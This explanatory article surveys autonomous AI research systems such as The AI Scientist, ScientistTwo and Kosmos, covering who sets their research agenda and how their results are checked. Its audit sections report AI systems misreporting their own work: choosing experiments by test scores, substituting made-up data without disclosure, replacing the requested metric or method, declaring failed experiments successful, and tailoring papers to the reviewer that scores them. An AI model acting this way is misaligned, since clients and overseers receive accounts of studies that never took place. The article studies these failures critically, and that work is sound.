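# AI systems that carry out research on their own, and who sets their agenda

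## What an AI research system is and which decisions set its agenda

An AI research system is software built on language models that carries out several stages of a study, from question or hypothesis to written findings, with little human help. Universities and companies have built such systems since 2024, mostly for machine learning and data analysis, where whole experiments can run on a computer. The survey *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) puts the lowest price of a complete paper at about 15 dollars. It also finds AI reliable at structured work supported by sources and tools, but fragile on tasks that need new ideas or scientific judgment. The client is whoever the research is for, whether or not they pay for it, and the supplier is whoever builds or runs the system. Together they decide much of the research agenda, which is the set of questions a person, organization or field works on and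 their order of priority.

Most of these systems consist of one or more agents, which Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, describe as language models "connected to tools and run in a loop". The model proposes an action, such as a database search. Ordinary software carries it out and returns the result to the model as text, and the model then proposes the next action. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes agents from single prompts and fixed workflows by this loop, because it allows a change of approach when the first attempt fails. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, count a system as a research agent if it, rather than a person, selects the next action in at least one stage of a study.

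### The stages of a run

Suppose a city has halved its bus fare on some routes and pays a supplier to study what happened.

The agent usually starts by searching databases of papers and taking notes on earlier fare cuts. It then forms a question, perhaps whether the cut brought in new riders or only made existing trips cheaper. To answer it, the agent might plan to compare the cheaper routes with the unchanged ones, before and after the cut. It writes code that loads the ticket records and calculates the difference. (In chemistry or biology, this stage is an experiment carried out by robots or people.) During the analysis, the agent may find that a college campus opened on one of the cheaper routes, and repeat the calculation without that route. It then drafts a report with charts and citations. Finally, a language model, often the same one in another role, reviews the draft, and the agent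 revises it.

Real systems vary the order of these stages. The AI Scientist, which writes machine-learning papers, proposes ideas first and then discards any that are too similar to existing work (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, 2026). Later stages also feed back into earlier ones. Guo, Di and colleagues consider this feedback the difference between these systems and software that automates isolated tasks (*Autonomous scientific discovery*, 2026).

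### The decisions that make an agenda

A system can complete all of those stages without anyone's approval and still make almost none of the choices. Ding and colleagues therefore record initiative (who selects the problem or the next action) separately from execution (whether the system runs experiments without approval at each step) and judgment (who decides whether the evidence is good enough). Of the 24 systems they examined, 21 had at least one disclosed point where a person was involved, often to supply the topic.

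In the bus study, the city's transport department sets the research area, the theme the question has to fall within, by asking about fares. This excludes questions about whether the buses run often enough or go where people work. People tend to keep control of the area even when they give up the next decision, the choice of question. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), agents formed their own questions, but a person had named the area in a sentence or two.

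The research question is the specific thing a study sets out to find out. "Did ridership rise?" and "did poorer riders save money?" are both questions about fares, and a mayor who championed the fare cut may well prefer whichever makes it look better. Letting the system choose the question does not make the choice neutral. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that choosing a problem differs in kind from solving one, since it draws on a sense of what matters and what a community needs, and that current systems lean towards problems that are measurable and rich in data. A system left to itself will probably ask about boardings, which ticket machines count, rather than about the people who used to turn down jobs across town, for whom there is no count.

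Somebody also supplies the data and the measure of success. The city might provide ticket records, or the supplier might buy location data from phones. Success might mean more trips, or more trips per dollar of lost revenue. In a battery example from *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, a system looks for materials with high ionic conductivity, and not for ones that a factory could make or recycle, because it inherited that preference from people.

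When people leave these choices open, incidental details such as the order of a list can decide them. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) gave two open-source AI research systems a classification task they had invented so that it could not have been in the models' training data. The systems had to pick four of 20 datasets, and they tended to choose those on which earlier methods had scored well, or just the first few on the list. Their choice of metric changed with the order in which the instructions listed the options, and they sometimes replaced the metric the user had asked for.

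Output selection is the choice of which finished studies or results the client or the public sees. Luo and colleagues found that both systems did this during a run, picking which experiments to report by an internal score that included results on the test data, which researchers hold back for the final measurement. The systems favored experiments that did well on the test data even when their earlier results were weak. A supplier could also select after the run, for example by producing forty bus studies overnight and handing over the three it likes. Ding and colleagues counted 16 of 24 systems that disclose how they select results, but the figure is rough because a second coder agreed with the first on this item for only six of ten systems.

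Decisions about funding and publication also set the agenda. The city pays for the research, so it can stop after one study or order another. If the contract also lets it withhold the report, an unwelcome finding may never be published. Suppliers can hold this power too. For example, Yamada and colleagues decided in advance to withdraw their system's papers after peer review, regardless of the outcome.

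*Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) argues that research priorities get their authority from people deliberating about them, however well a machine could predict the result. This would be true, it argues, even if an AI that understood human values perfectly might choose questions better than today's scientists and funders, who consult the public very little. The paper would still let AI make many routine choices, provided people keep control of the standards. This argument about legitimacy will mostly persuade readers who already think that setting priorities is more like voting than forecasting.

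*The Industrialization of Research* (2026) raises a more practical worry that if a few large AI programmes came to dominate research, questions outside their priorities would become slower and harder to fund. So far, thousands of researchers have shaped the agenda, and some follow leads that no committee would have backed. The strength of this worry depends on how many suppliers there are and how much their choices differ.

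### Research autonomy

Human researchers do not choose freely either. Research autonomy is the degree to which researchers, rather than funders, employers or suppliers, choose their questions and methods. In *Who Decides a Scientist's Research Agenda?*, the sociologist Uwe Schimank (2025) describes how a German professor's own choices interact with constraints set by others to determine the professor's topic. The professor's choices come from training, acquired skills and the field's shared sense of which problems come next. Schimank counts these choices as autonomous because they involve only scientific considerations.

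The constraints work through regulation, moral pressure against certain topics, time, money, opportunities to publish, careers and reputation. Schimank rates money, careers and reputation as the serious threats, though nobody in Germany can order a professor to study something. In large parts of the natural and technical sciences, professors cannot do research without outside grants, and they bend their topics to fit what the funders advertise. The researcher's "protected space" is the range of questions, theories and methods that remains, together with the time to pursue them undisturbed.

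Schimank cites a remark by Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, that whoever sets the constraints need not care "who selects the optimisation criterion". The city could let the system choose the question but give it only ticket records, pay for a single week, and require the answer as a ridership figure, which would leave hardly any questions to choose from. One therefore has to ask both who picked the question and which questions were available. Different bodies usually set these constraints without coordinating, so each can deny having restricted anyone even though their combined constraints do.

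The account only partly fits machines. A language model has no salary, so career incentives act on the people around it, such as an academic who needs publications. The other half, the scientist's own preferences, has no settled counterpart in software. In *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, Krenn and Champion (2026) call interest one of the main drivers of research direction, but acknowledge that they cannot yet explain what makes an idea interesting, even with ratings of more than 4,000 AI-generated ideas. In an AI research system, training and instructions take the place of preferences, and the client may not control either.

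### Three kinds of check

A client that cannot check a study has to trust the supplier. Ding and colleagues rank checks by how independent they are of the system that made the claim. A proof checker rejects a wrong proof however persuasively it is presented, but an agent can mislead an expert reviewer, and a hidden instruction can influence a language model used as a reviewer.

A mechanical check is a test that a computer can complete without judgment. The strongest is the proof checker. In Lean, a widely used proof checker, the author writes a proof as code and a small program confirms that every step follows the rules of logic. Gusev and Bernal Neira stress that this verifies only the formal statement. A definition may differ from what the author meant, or the theorem's conditions may be impossible to meet, which makes it true but applicable to no cases. They cite a 2026 project in which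 34 of 71 Lean tasks passed because of a shortcut in a definition.

Rerunning the code is a more limited test. It could confirm for the city that this program, run on these ticket records, gives a 9 percent rise in trips, but not that the fare caused the rise. An exact rerun may also need the seeds (the numbers that fix a program's random choices), and only 9 of the 24 systems in Ding and colleagues' sample release seeds or run logs.

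In AI review, a language model assesses a study, sometimes in the role of a peer reviewer. The AI conference AAAI-26 used it on all 22,977 main-track submissions. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that participants in the organisers' survey preferred the AI reviews to the human ones on several criteria, including technical accuracy. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), Kim, Yoon and colleagues had 45 scientists rate 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. A reviewer built on the model GPT-5.2 scored 60% on a composite of correctness, significance and evidence, compared with 48% for the best-rated human reviewer of each paper. But pairs of AI reviewers raised the same points more often than pairs of humans did (21% against 3%), so a panel of AI reviewers brings fewer viewpoints than its size suggests.

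AI reviewers can miss omissions, including those created by output selection. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The remaining seven were all omissions. In one paper, for instance, Litvak had deleted the statement that the authors had reported all their measures. Litvak did not count false alarms, and the models date from March to June 2026, so newer ones may do better. Still, a reviewer of the bus report would see three studies and no mention of the other thirty-seven. Luo and colleagues found that a language model looking for methodological faults was close to chance when given only the paper (51% accuracy), but reached 74% when it also had the logs and code.

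Expert reviewers, people who know the field, can say whether a question was worth asking and whether a method suits the field's conventions. Kim and colleagues found AI reviewers weak on both points. Experts can also ask the supplier how many studies it ran. They are less good at finding errors. In the controlled trials that Gusev and Bernal Neira collect, reviewers found between a quarter and a third of the planted errors or weaknesses. (The manuscripts and errors differed from Litvak's, so the figures can't be used to rank people against machines.) Experts also disagree with each other, so one favourable verdict is weak evidence that a study is right. Kim and colleagues recall two experiments at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in which a second committee rejected about half of the papers that the first had accepted.

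A physical experiment is a further test, and argument can't change its result. If a model predicts that a film will conduct well and the measurement shows otherwise, the prediction fails. The measurement covers only that sample under those conditions, though, and any broader claim is again interpretation. The closest equivalent for the bus study would be to halve the fare on another set of routes and measure the effect. Such tests rarely determine what the systems do next. Of the nine systems in Ding and colleagues' sample that feed results into their next step, only one let an outside measurement decide that step, and it predates language-model agents.

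### From law-finding programs to the whole research cycle

Around 1980 a series of programs called BACON searched tables of numbers for scientific laws. If two quantities rose together, the program tried their ratio, and if one rose while the other fell, it tried their product. It stopped when a term stayed constant. Take three made-up planets at distances D of 1, 4 and 9 from their sun, with orbital periods P of 1, 8 and 27. D and P rise together, so the program tries D/P, which falls as D rises. It therefore multiplies D/P by D to get D²/P, which rises. Multiplying these two new terms gives D³/P², which equals 1 for every planet. That is Kepler's third law. *Rediscovering Physics with BACON.3* also reports the ideal gas law, and Langley (1981), in *BACON.5*, reports Snell's law of refraction and the conservation of momentum. People had already picked the variables and supplied the measurements.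 That may have been much of the work, since in *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes* (1990), four of the 14 people given data equivalent to Kepler's as unlabelled numbers found his law.

The robot scientist Adam, which Ross King's team built in the 2000s, could run its own experiments. It proposed which yeast genes might code for enzymes that biologists had not traced to any gene, then grew the relevant strains, measured their growth and interpreted the results. Adam tested 20 such hypotheses and found support for 12 that had no earlier evidence. This was new knowledge, but Gusev and Bernal Neira point out that people had engineered the model of the organism, the assays, the search space and the hardware in advance. Scientists also designed the basic format of the experiments, including the growth conditions, according to the University of Cambridge's *Rusty C3PO*.

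Since 2024, systems built on language models have attempted the whole research cycle with much less preparation. The AI Scientist at first needed a human-written code template for each experiment, but a year later it no longer did. Kosmos is a commercial example, and its supplier sells runs to laboratories and drug companies. People still set mainly the starting point. Gusev and Bernal Neira find that in most of these systems a person chooses the question or the dataset.

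## The AI Scientist: machine-learning papers from a given topic

The AI Scientist takes a topic in machine learning and returns a complete paper. Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, built it with researchers at the University of British Columbia, the Vector Institute in Toronto and the University of Oxford. They released a first version in 2024 and a second in 2025, and described both in *Nature* in March 2026. The code is public, so outside researchers have been able to examine how the system makes its choices.

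### From a topic to a paper

A person first names a subfield of machine learning. The system builds an archive of ideas in that subfield, each with a title, a hypothesis and a plan for experiments. In the first version, the model generates new ideas by varying those already in the archive, and scores each from 1 to 10 for interest, novelty and feasibility. Its instructions describe it as an "ambitious AI PhD student" looking to publish, so part of the standard for a good question is whether it looks publishable. To check whether an idea is new, the system searches a database of papers for up to ten rounds.

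In template mode, a person supplies working code for a simple experiment, such as training a small language model on the works of Shakespeare. The system plans up to five experiments and edits the code to run them one after another. If the code crashes, the system reads the error message and tries to fix the code, up to four times. Because the system starts from supplied code, the research stays close to what that code can do.

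In template-free mode, the system writes its own code and searches a tree of possible experiments. It gets a basic version working, tunes the settings, runs the main experiments, and then removes components one at a time to see which matter (an ablation study). In one run, it tested whether slowing down part of a network's learning would stop an image classifier from relying on shortcuts, such as the color of a digit. It started with colored handwritten digits and later added photographs of faces and birds.

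Each node of the tree is one attempt, with its own plan, code, results and charts. If the code crashes, or a model that can read images flags the charts as misleading, the system marks the node as buggy and may try to fix it later. A language model picks the most promising of the working nodes based on their results, how training progressed and the quality of the charts. The system then tries several refinements in parallel. At the end of each stage, a model picks one node as the starting point for the next stage, and the system drops the other branches. The system therefore selects among many attempts before it writes a paper.

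To write the paper, the system fills in a blank conference template section by section from its notes and charts. It searches for work to cite in 20 rounds and writes a reason for including each reference. The whole process takes several hours, and sometimes more than 15.

Some limits on what the AI Scientist can study come from engineering decisions. In template-free mode, each experiment can run for at most an hour, and the prompt lists ten example datasets, though people can add others. These limits largely rule out questions about very large models or rare data, even though nobody decided that the system should avoid them. The limits work like the constraints of time and money that Schimank describes for professors.

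### The automated reviewer

The AI Scientist can write papers faster than people can review them, so Yamada and colleagues also built an automated reviewer using OpenAI's o4-mini model. It writes five reviews of a paper, following the NeurIPS conference's guidelines. The model then acts as the area chair, the person who weighs the reviews at a conference, and decides whether to accept the paper.

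The researchers compared the automated reviewer's decisions with real ones from ICLR, another leading machine-learning conference. Their main measure was balanced accuracy, which averages the share of accepted papers that the reviewer accepts and the share of rejected papers that it rejects. Random guessing scores about 50%. The automated reviewer scored 69% on papers from 2017 to 2024 and 66% on papers from 2025, which the model could not have seen in training. Human committees also scored 66% in the 2021 NeurIPS experiment with two committees per paper.

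The automated reviewer and the human committees had the same average error rate, but they erred in opposite directions. Of the 2025 papers that ICLR had rejected, the automated reviewer accepted 52%, while the human committees made this mistake 17% of the time. Of the papers that their conference had accepted, the automated reviewer rejected 17% and the human committees rejected 52%. The comparison is rough because the two sets of papers came from different conferences. The automated reviewer is more lenient, so its approval is weak evidence that a paper is good.

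Yamada and colleagues used it to track how the system improves. Papers scored higher when the system ran on newer models, and the models' release dates accounted for about half of the variation in scores. Scores also rose as the limit on experiments per paper increased from 5 nodes to 30, though they averaged about 4 out of 10 or lower in that test. With the best models available in 2025, the typical paper came close to the borderline for workshop acceptance. The trend is probably real, but some of it could reflect better writing, which is easier for a language model to judge than whether an experiment was sound.

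### The workshop test

To test the system with human reviewers, the team chose a workshop at ICLR 2025 called I Can't Believe It's Not Better, which collects negative results and other disappointments in deep learning. The organizers agreed to take part. The team prompted the system with the workshop's theme, and the system produced ideas, experiments and papers.

People then filtered the output at every stage. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) reports that the researchers picked three promising ideas out of 40. They wanted ideas that fitted the workshop, code that ran and correctly implemented the idea, and properly formatted manuscripts. They submitted three papers without editing them.

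The reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers came from an AI system, but not which ones. One of the three AI-generated papers received scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the average threshold for acceptance and, according to Sakana AI, higher than 55% of the papers by people. The other two fell short of the threshold. The organizers said they would very likely have accepted the successful paper, but the team withdrew it, as agreed beforehand, to avoid setting a precedent before the field had rules for disclosing and judging such work.

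This was a fairly low bar. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference, and the team's own researchers judged none of the three papers good enough for the main conference. The successful paper also reported a negative result, which the workshop was looking for.

Yamada and colleagues argue that the filtering only saved money, since the system would have produced the same three papers anyway, along with many others. They are right about those three, but we don't know how good the others would have been. One in three is the success rate for papers that experts had already picked, and a client who received everything the system wrote should expect a lower rate. Estimating that rate would require a run in which the researchers report every output.

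People therefore controlled the start and end of the process. The organizers set the research area through their theme, the system formed the questions and chose the methods, and the team decided which papers anyone else would see. Sakana AI commissioned the research from its own system, with no outside client. It was also the most obvious beneficiary, since six of the eight people who wrote the *Nature* paper were its employees or consultants. Other researchers gained free use of the code, but reviewers gained little, and Yamada and colleagues warn that such systems could overwhelm peer review.

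### The audit for four faults

Luo and colleagues gave the second version of The AI Scientist and a similar program, Agent Laboratory, the invented task of learning a hidden rule for accepting or rejecting strings of colored shapes. They looked for four faults: preferring easy benchmarks (standard test datasets), leaking test data into training, misusing metrics, and selecting results after the fact.

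The 20 benchmarks came in five levels of difficulty, which were hidden from the systems. Without information on earlier results, The AI Scientist spread its choices evenly across the levels. When the prompt gave the best earlier score on each benchmark, 47% of its choices came from the easiest level. Agent Laboratory did not choose by difficulty, but in 82% of the runs in which it made a choice, it took the first four benchmarks on the list.

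To test for leakage, the researchers flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random. A program that had learned the rule perfectly would score about 80% or 70%, so a much higher score would suggest that it had seen the test labels. The AI Scientist exceeded this limit in five of 20 runs, including three in which it scored 100%. It had done so by replacing the data it was given with a smaller sample or with made-up data, not by seeing the test labels, and its papers did not always mention the replacement. Agent Laboratory also replaced its data in two runs and disclosed neither case. In a talk about the audit, *Hidden Pitfalls of AI Scientist Agents*, Kasirzadeh (2025) said that the systems do peek at test data, but the paper found no case of it. Undisclosed substitution is hardly better for a client, who receives a description of a study that never took place.

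For the third fault, the researchers defined two equally valid measures of accuracy and arranged the test data so that one would give a worse score. Neither system consistently picked the measure with the better score. When the instructions listed a certain measure first, Agent Laboratory reported only that measure in all 20 runs, whether or not it gave the better score. The AI Scientist reported neither measure in 30% to 60% of runs, depending on the setup, and used others instead.

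The most serious fault was choosing which experiment to report based on its test results. The researchers took five finished experiments and ranked them by their results on the training and validation data, which a system may properly use to choose between methods. They then swapped the test results so that the top-ranked experiment had the worst test score and the lowest-ranked had the best. A system that ignored test results would have made the same choices as before. The AI Scientist had never picked the lowest-ranked experiment before the swap, but afterwards it did so in 49% of 200 trials. For Agent Laboratory, the figure rose from 1% to 10%. If a system tries enough methods, one of them will do well on a given test set by luck, and a paper that reports only that one will overstate how well the method works on new data.

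Luo and colleagues used the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash to look for these faults. For each fault, they assembled 200 projects, half of which had it. Leakage and misuse of metrics were rare or absent in the systems' own work, so the researchers added them by hand. In the table, a false alarm is a project that the model flagged even though it didn't have the fault.

| Fault | Paper alone: caught | Paper alone: false alarms | With logs and code: caught | With logs and code: false alarms |
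|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy benchmarks | 67% | 52% | 87% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 47% | 56% | 83% | 22% |
| Misuse of metrics | 42% | 44% | 76% | 29% |
| Selection after the fact | 32% | 25% | 67% | 27% |

Given only the paper, the model missed two-thirds of the cases of selection. Selection is the fault that matters most to a client who wants to know what else the supplier found. Newer models or experts may do better, but no reviewer can recover facts that the paper leaves out. The city that commissioned the bus study should therefore require the logs and code in its contract. Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require them too.

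Even then, somebody has to read them. Given logs and code, the model flagged on average 78% of the studies with a fault and 30% of those without one. At those rates, if 20 out of 100 studies had a particular fault, it would flag about 16 of them and about 24 of the other 80. Most of its 40 warnings would be wrong, and an expert would have to go through them all.

### How runs failed with the models of 2025

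Trehan and Chopra made four attempts with a deliberately simple system, and three failed. Agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro combined pairs of published papers to generate new ideas, planned the experiments and assessed the results. Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the code and the drafts.

The most instructive failures came from agents that quietly changed the study. One attempt tried to add a planning method to a world model, a network that predicts how an environment will respond to actions. Training hit a time limit after 1% of the steps. The coding agent treated the slowness as an error and replaced the planning method with a simpler, standard one, so the experiment no longer tested the idea. Another plan assumed that the program would learn from fixed recordings, although the method it built on learns by acting in its environment. Once, the agents went ahead with a comparison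 even though their copy of the existing method performed 95% below its established level.

The agents also tended to declare success when the experiments had plainly failed, and their drafts described modest work as "the first ever paper" in its area. Trehan and Chopra attribute some of this to the agents reading their own summary reports instead of the raw output, and suspect that training models to please users makes it worse. A client who relied on such a summary would not learn that the experiment had failed or that the plan had changed.

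The fourth attempt produced a paper on why a plausible way of detecting jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) does not work. Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required AI systems as first authors, accepted it and 47 others from 254 submissions. Like The AI Scientist's workshop paper, it reported a negative result. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, but a system that struggles to get methods working will have more negative results to write up.

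People did more in these attempts than the headline suggests. Trehan and Chopra picked the three fields and consulted the source papers' authors before choosing four ideas. They ended most of the failed experiments themselves. In the successful attempt, it took a person to notice that some of the output was degenerate, and people edited the draft with Claude over two rounds, partly to tone down its claims. Trehan and Chopra still rated the experiments and the writing as at least 95% the work of AI on the conference's checklist, so self-reported autonomy is a poor guide to how much people contributed.

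Four attempts are too few to show how common each failure is. They also reflect the models of mid-2025, and Gusev and Bernal Neira warn against treating a limitation measured on one model as a limit on what AI can do later. Systems built on 2026 models already look considerably stronger.

### ScientistTwo: better methods for other people's problems

Google's ScientistTwo starts from a published paper. In *ScientistTwo*, Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2026) gave the system 107 papers, with their code, from the leading conferences ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML, and asked it to beat the published methods. The system used Claude Opus 4.8 for most of the coding and Gemini 3.6 Flash for nearly everything else.

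The system first lists the weaknesses of the published method and proposes fixes, ranked by novelty. It reproduces the original result on part of the data and tests an idea on the same part. Ideas that do well go on to the full set of benchmarks, and the system uses both successes and failures to propose the next round of ideas. Once an idea succeeds, the system removes components to find out where the gain comes from, and then drafts a paper. An AI reviewer called ScholarPeer scores the draft. If the score is below 8 out of 10, the system runs more experiments to answer the criticism.

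ScientistTwo improved on the published method in 86 of the 107 cases. The average gain was 25%, but the median was 7.7%, because a few very large gains pulled up the average. In one typical case, the system improved a method for forecasting time series, such as electricity use and exchange rates, by deciding more carefully how much to rely on similar stretches of past data. This lowered the average squared error across seven benchmarks by about 2.5%. Such gains are useful and resemble much of what people publish at these conferences.

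ScholarPeer gave the papers an average of 7.5, but the system had revised them to satisfy that reviewer. A second AI reviewer, from Stanford, was not used in the revisions and gave the papers 5.7. It gave 5.5 to the original NeurIPS papers, 5.2 to those from ICLR and 6.1 to those from ICML. The ICML papers were all spotlights, a distinction for the better papers. The Stanford reviewer gave 2.5 to three papers by the second version of The AI Scientist. Nam and colleagues found that the first round of revision raised both reviewers' scores. The second raised ScholarPeer's from 6.9 to 7.6, but Stanford's fell from 5.8 to 5.7. By then the system was probably tailoring the papers to ScholarPeer more than it was improving the research.

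Nine experienced human reviewers also scored the 33 papers the system produced from the NeurIPS problems, comparing them with papers by human researchers. On a scale where 3 means equal quality, the overall average was 3.0. The reviewers slightly preferred the human papers for the soundness of their methods (2.9) and the system's papers for their choice of baselines and benchmarks (3.5). These scores are much better evidence than an AI reviewer's, but they leave out the five NeurIPS problems on which the system failed.

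Nam and colleagues also audited 49 of the papers and their code. Rerunning the code reproduced the reported scores in every case. Before the system had agents to find and correct errors, the description of the method matched the code in only 39 of 50 papers, and 19 of 1,840 references were invented. With these agents, both problems disappeared. This improves on the systems that Luo and colleagues tested, but the system's supplier ran the audit, and the correcting agents looked for the same errors that the audit counted.

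A run took about two and a half days and cost $3,765 on average across 33 NeurIPS problems. Since ScientistTwo succeeded on 33 of the 38 problems, these figures probably leave out the failures. Nam and colleagues acknowledge that many academic laboratories may be unable to afford the system.

It had less freedom to choose than The AI Scientist. Its research questions came from the 107 papers, as did the datasets and metrics that define an improvement. Conference reviewers had already judged the questions worth publishing. Nam and colleagues then took the NeurIPS and ICLR papers from the test set of AutoSOTA, a system that tunes published code, and used AutoSOTA's filters to pick the ICML papers. Those filters require, among other things, that the results can be reproduced. This makes sense for a test, but it restricts the system to questions where working code and a numerical score already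 exist.

A system can also go wrong by optimizing an inherited metric. Nam and colleagues describe how AutoSOTA made one published solver 16.7% faster, mainly by cutting its iterations from 50 to 10. Those iterations kept the solutions within the constraints, but the target measured only speed. ScientistTwo guards against this by testing on the paper's full set of benchmarks and forbidding changes to the evaluation. It also has its own standard for what counts as a contribution. For a paper on medical time series, it found a variant that beat the published method on five of six metrics, but rejected the variant because the gain came from generic training techniques rather than the new idea.

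In one case, ScientistTwo improved on a published method for tokenization, the step that splits text into the units a language model reads, by 10.9%. Nam and colleagues then had it improve on its own method, and it gained another 9.6%, and 8.2% in a third round. More rounds could presumably follow for as long as someone was willing to pay for them, but they would all still be about tokenization.

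## Kosmos: research runs sold to laboratories and drug companies

Kosmos works on questions supplied by clients, whereas ScientistTwo took its questions from published papers. Edison Scientific, a company in San Francisco, launched Kosmos in November 2025 at $200 a run. The first users were mostly academic biologists, and drug companies began using it in 2026.

### From a dataset to a report

The client supplies a dataset and a research objective, which can be a few sentences or a page of instructions. *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) describes how the system then works in cycles, each time assigning up to ten tasks to agents working in parallel. Some agents write and run code on the dataset, while others search for papers and read them. Kosmos adds summaries of their results to a "world model", a structured record of the run's findings, which it uses to propose the next tasks.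 Without this record, Kosmos would lose track of its work, because a language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once.

In an average run, Kosmos reads about 1,500 papers and executes 42,000 lines of code. When it judges that it has met the objective, it writes up its main findings in three or four reports. Each statement links to the code or paper it is based on.

In one run, Alzheimer's researchers gave Kosmos data on gene activity in the brains of mice aged 6 to 28 months. They wanted to know why neurons in the entorhinal cortex, one of the first regions the disease affects, are more vulnerable than similar neurons elsewhere. Kosmos found that the gene Atp10a was more active in the vulnerable neurons. According to the literature it searched, the gene codes for a flippase, an enzyme that helps keep certain fats on the inner side of the cell membrane. The gene's activity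 fell with age. Kosmos checked whether other flippases made up for the loss, but nine of them had declined too. It therefore proposed that aging neurons expose a fat that prompts the brain's immune cells to eat them.

Edison's data analysis agent found the same pattern in all five repeat analyses of the same data and in all five analyses of a different group's mouse data. In data from people with Alzheimer's, four of five analyses did too. This is decent evidence that the genes behave as Kosmos described, but establishing that immune cells eat the neurons would take a laboratory experiment.

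Scientists gave Kosmos very different amounts of freedom in the seven discoveries the paper describes. For a study of type 2 diabetes, they told it to rank genetic variants by four criteria and to lay out each mechanism in a set order. For one on heart scarring, they named the statistical methods and the software packages. The Alzheimer's researchers asked more openly for "mechanisms of vulnerability". People had also cleaned and labeled the data, and how they did this changed what Kosmos focused on in early runs for three of the discoveries. The wording of the objective also made a difference. The client therefore sets the research area and much of the question, and Kosmos chooses the hypotheses and analyses within those limits.

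People also chose which findings to report. One run, on the order of events in Alzheimer's disease, lasted 35 cycles, but the team preferred the more cohesive findings from cycle 8. They wrote new titles and summaries for those findings and had Kosmos base its final report on them. According to the launch announcement, *Kosmos* (Rodriques and Hinks, 2025), Edison often runs the system several times on one objective to see which lines of research it pursues.

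Edison rebuilt Kosmos in May 2026. The original took one prompt and then worked alone, which could go badly wrong. *How We Built Kosmos* (White, Skarlinski and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asked whether it was safe to take two allergy pills in one day and got a complex model of how the body processes the drug. The new version is a persistent agent that writes its own code instead of choosing from a fixed set of tools. It discusses the approach with the client, accepts corrections during the work, and can email the client days later about a new paper. It can also run entirely on the client's own computers. Clients can now stop a run that has gone off course, but their involvement also makes it harder to tell afterwards which choices the system made.

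### The accuracy test

Mitchener and colleagues took 102 statements from three reports that they considered representative, and asked expert scientists to judge them. The experts did not get to see the code or papers that Kosmos had cited. For a statement about the data, they wrote their own analysis, and for one about the literature, they looked for support themselves. They judged 79.4% of the statements supported. Only one set of counts fits the published percentages:

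| Kind of statement | Supported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Interpretation | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% |

The 95% confidence interval for 81 out of 102 statements is roughly 71% to 86%. For interpretation, which had only 19 statements, it is about 36% to 77%. The true uncertainty is larger because all the statements came from three reports, and an error early in a run can affect many of them.

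A conclusion usually depends on several statements. If it depends on five, and each is independently right 79.4% of the time, the chance that all five are right is 0.794⁵, or about 32%. The ends of the confidence interval give about 18% and 47%. Errors in the same report are probably not independent, and if they cluster, more conclusions will be free of errors while others will contain several. A typical finding contains about 25 claims, so a client can expect about five to be wrong, without knowing which ones.

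Some of the errors were plain mistakes. In one report, Kosmos apparently mixed up the values for some of the mice, which turned a weak correlation into a strong one. Others were overstatements. A certain type of fat made up 31% of a group of membrane fats in cooled mice and 30% in warm ones, and Kosmos presented the difference as an adaptation to the cold. The expert objected that the untreated mice fell in between and that such a small change might not affect the membrane.

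The low score for interpretation is worse than it looks, because the experts were instructed to assume that the underlying results were correct and judged only whether the inference was reasonable. Most clients are paying for the interpretations, since a drug company wants to know which protein to target and has little use for a list of correlations.

The test's score doesn't show how often Kosmos's reports were too vague to check, because when an expert was unsure about an unclear statement, the organizers clarified it and asked for a definite verdict. Mitchener and colleagues call the experts independent, but the ten people they credit with evaluating Kosmos's output are all co-authors of the paper, and one of them managed the project at Edison. Other experts may also have taken part. The test covers only the 2025 version of Kosmos. In *Building AI-Native Biopharma*, Rodriques (2026) reports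 that the new version reproduced key stages in the development of a cancer drug, up to a mid-stage clinical trial, but gives no error rate.

Rodriques and Hinks warn clients that Kosmos often pursues "statistically significant yet scientifically irrelevant findings", and that longer runs are more likely to do so. Some of these findings will be flukes. An average run includes 166 data analyses, and if each tested for one nonexistent effect at the usual 5% significance threshold, about eight would still come out significant. Other findings will be real patterns that nobody in the field needs to know about. Mitchener and colleagues suspect that Kosmos treats statistically significant results as scientifically valuable, and acknowledge that their test did not measure whether it had chosen the most promising analyses. They know of no automated way to find the valuable results, so an expert scientist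 has to read everything.

### Three hypotheses checked by outsiders

In *When AI Does Science*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2025), neither of whom worked for Edison, audited three hypotheses that Kosmos had formed from public data on radiation biology. They compared each hypothesis with the results expected from randomly chosen genes in the same data.

The first hypothesis was that cells that start with more active DNA repair genes respond more strongly to radiation through p53, a protein that helps protect against cancer. In the four available cell lines, the relationship was weak and ran in the opposite direction, and 76% of random gene sets did at least as well. Nusrat and Nusrat call the hypothesis false. Four cell lines are too few to refute much, and far too few to support what Kosmos had presented as a discovery.

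The second hypothesis was that two genes, OGT and CDO1, would predict how breast cancer cells respond to radiation. About a third of random genes did at least as well as OGT. CDO1 had a correlation of 0.70 across 16 cell lines, which only 0.39% of random genes matched. Nusrat and Nusrat count this as a clear success, but Kosmos had already analyzed the same dataset, and 0.39% of 10,000 random genes is 39 genes. A system that searches thousands of genes for a strong correlation will find one like this even if it means nothing. CDO1 is therefore a good candidate for a test on new data, which Nusrat and Nusrat agree would be the ideal check.

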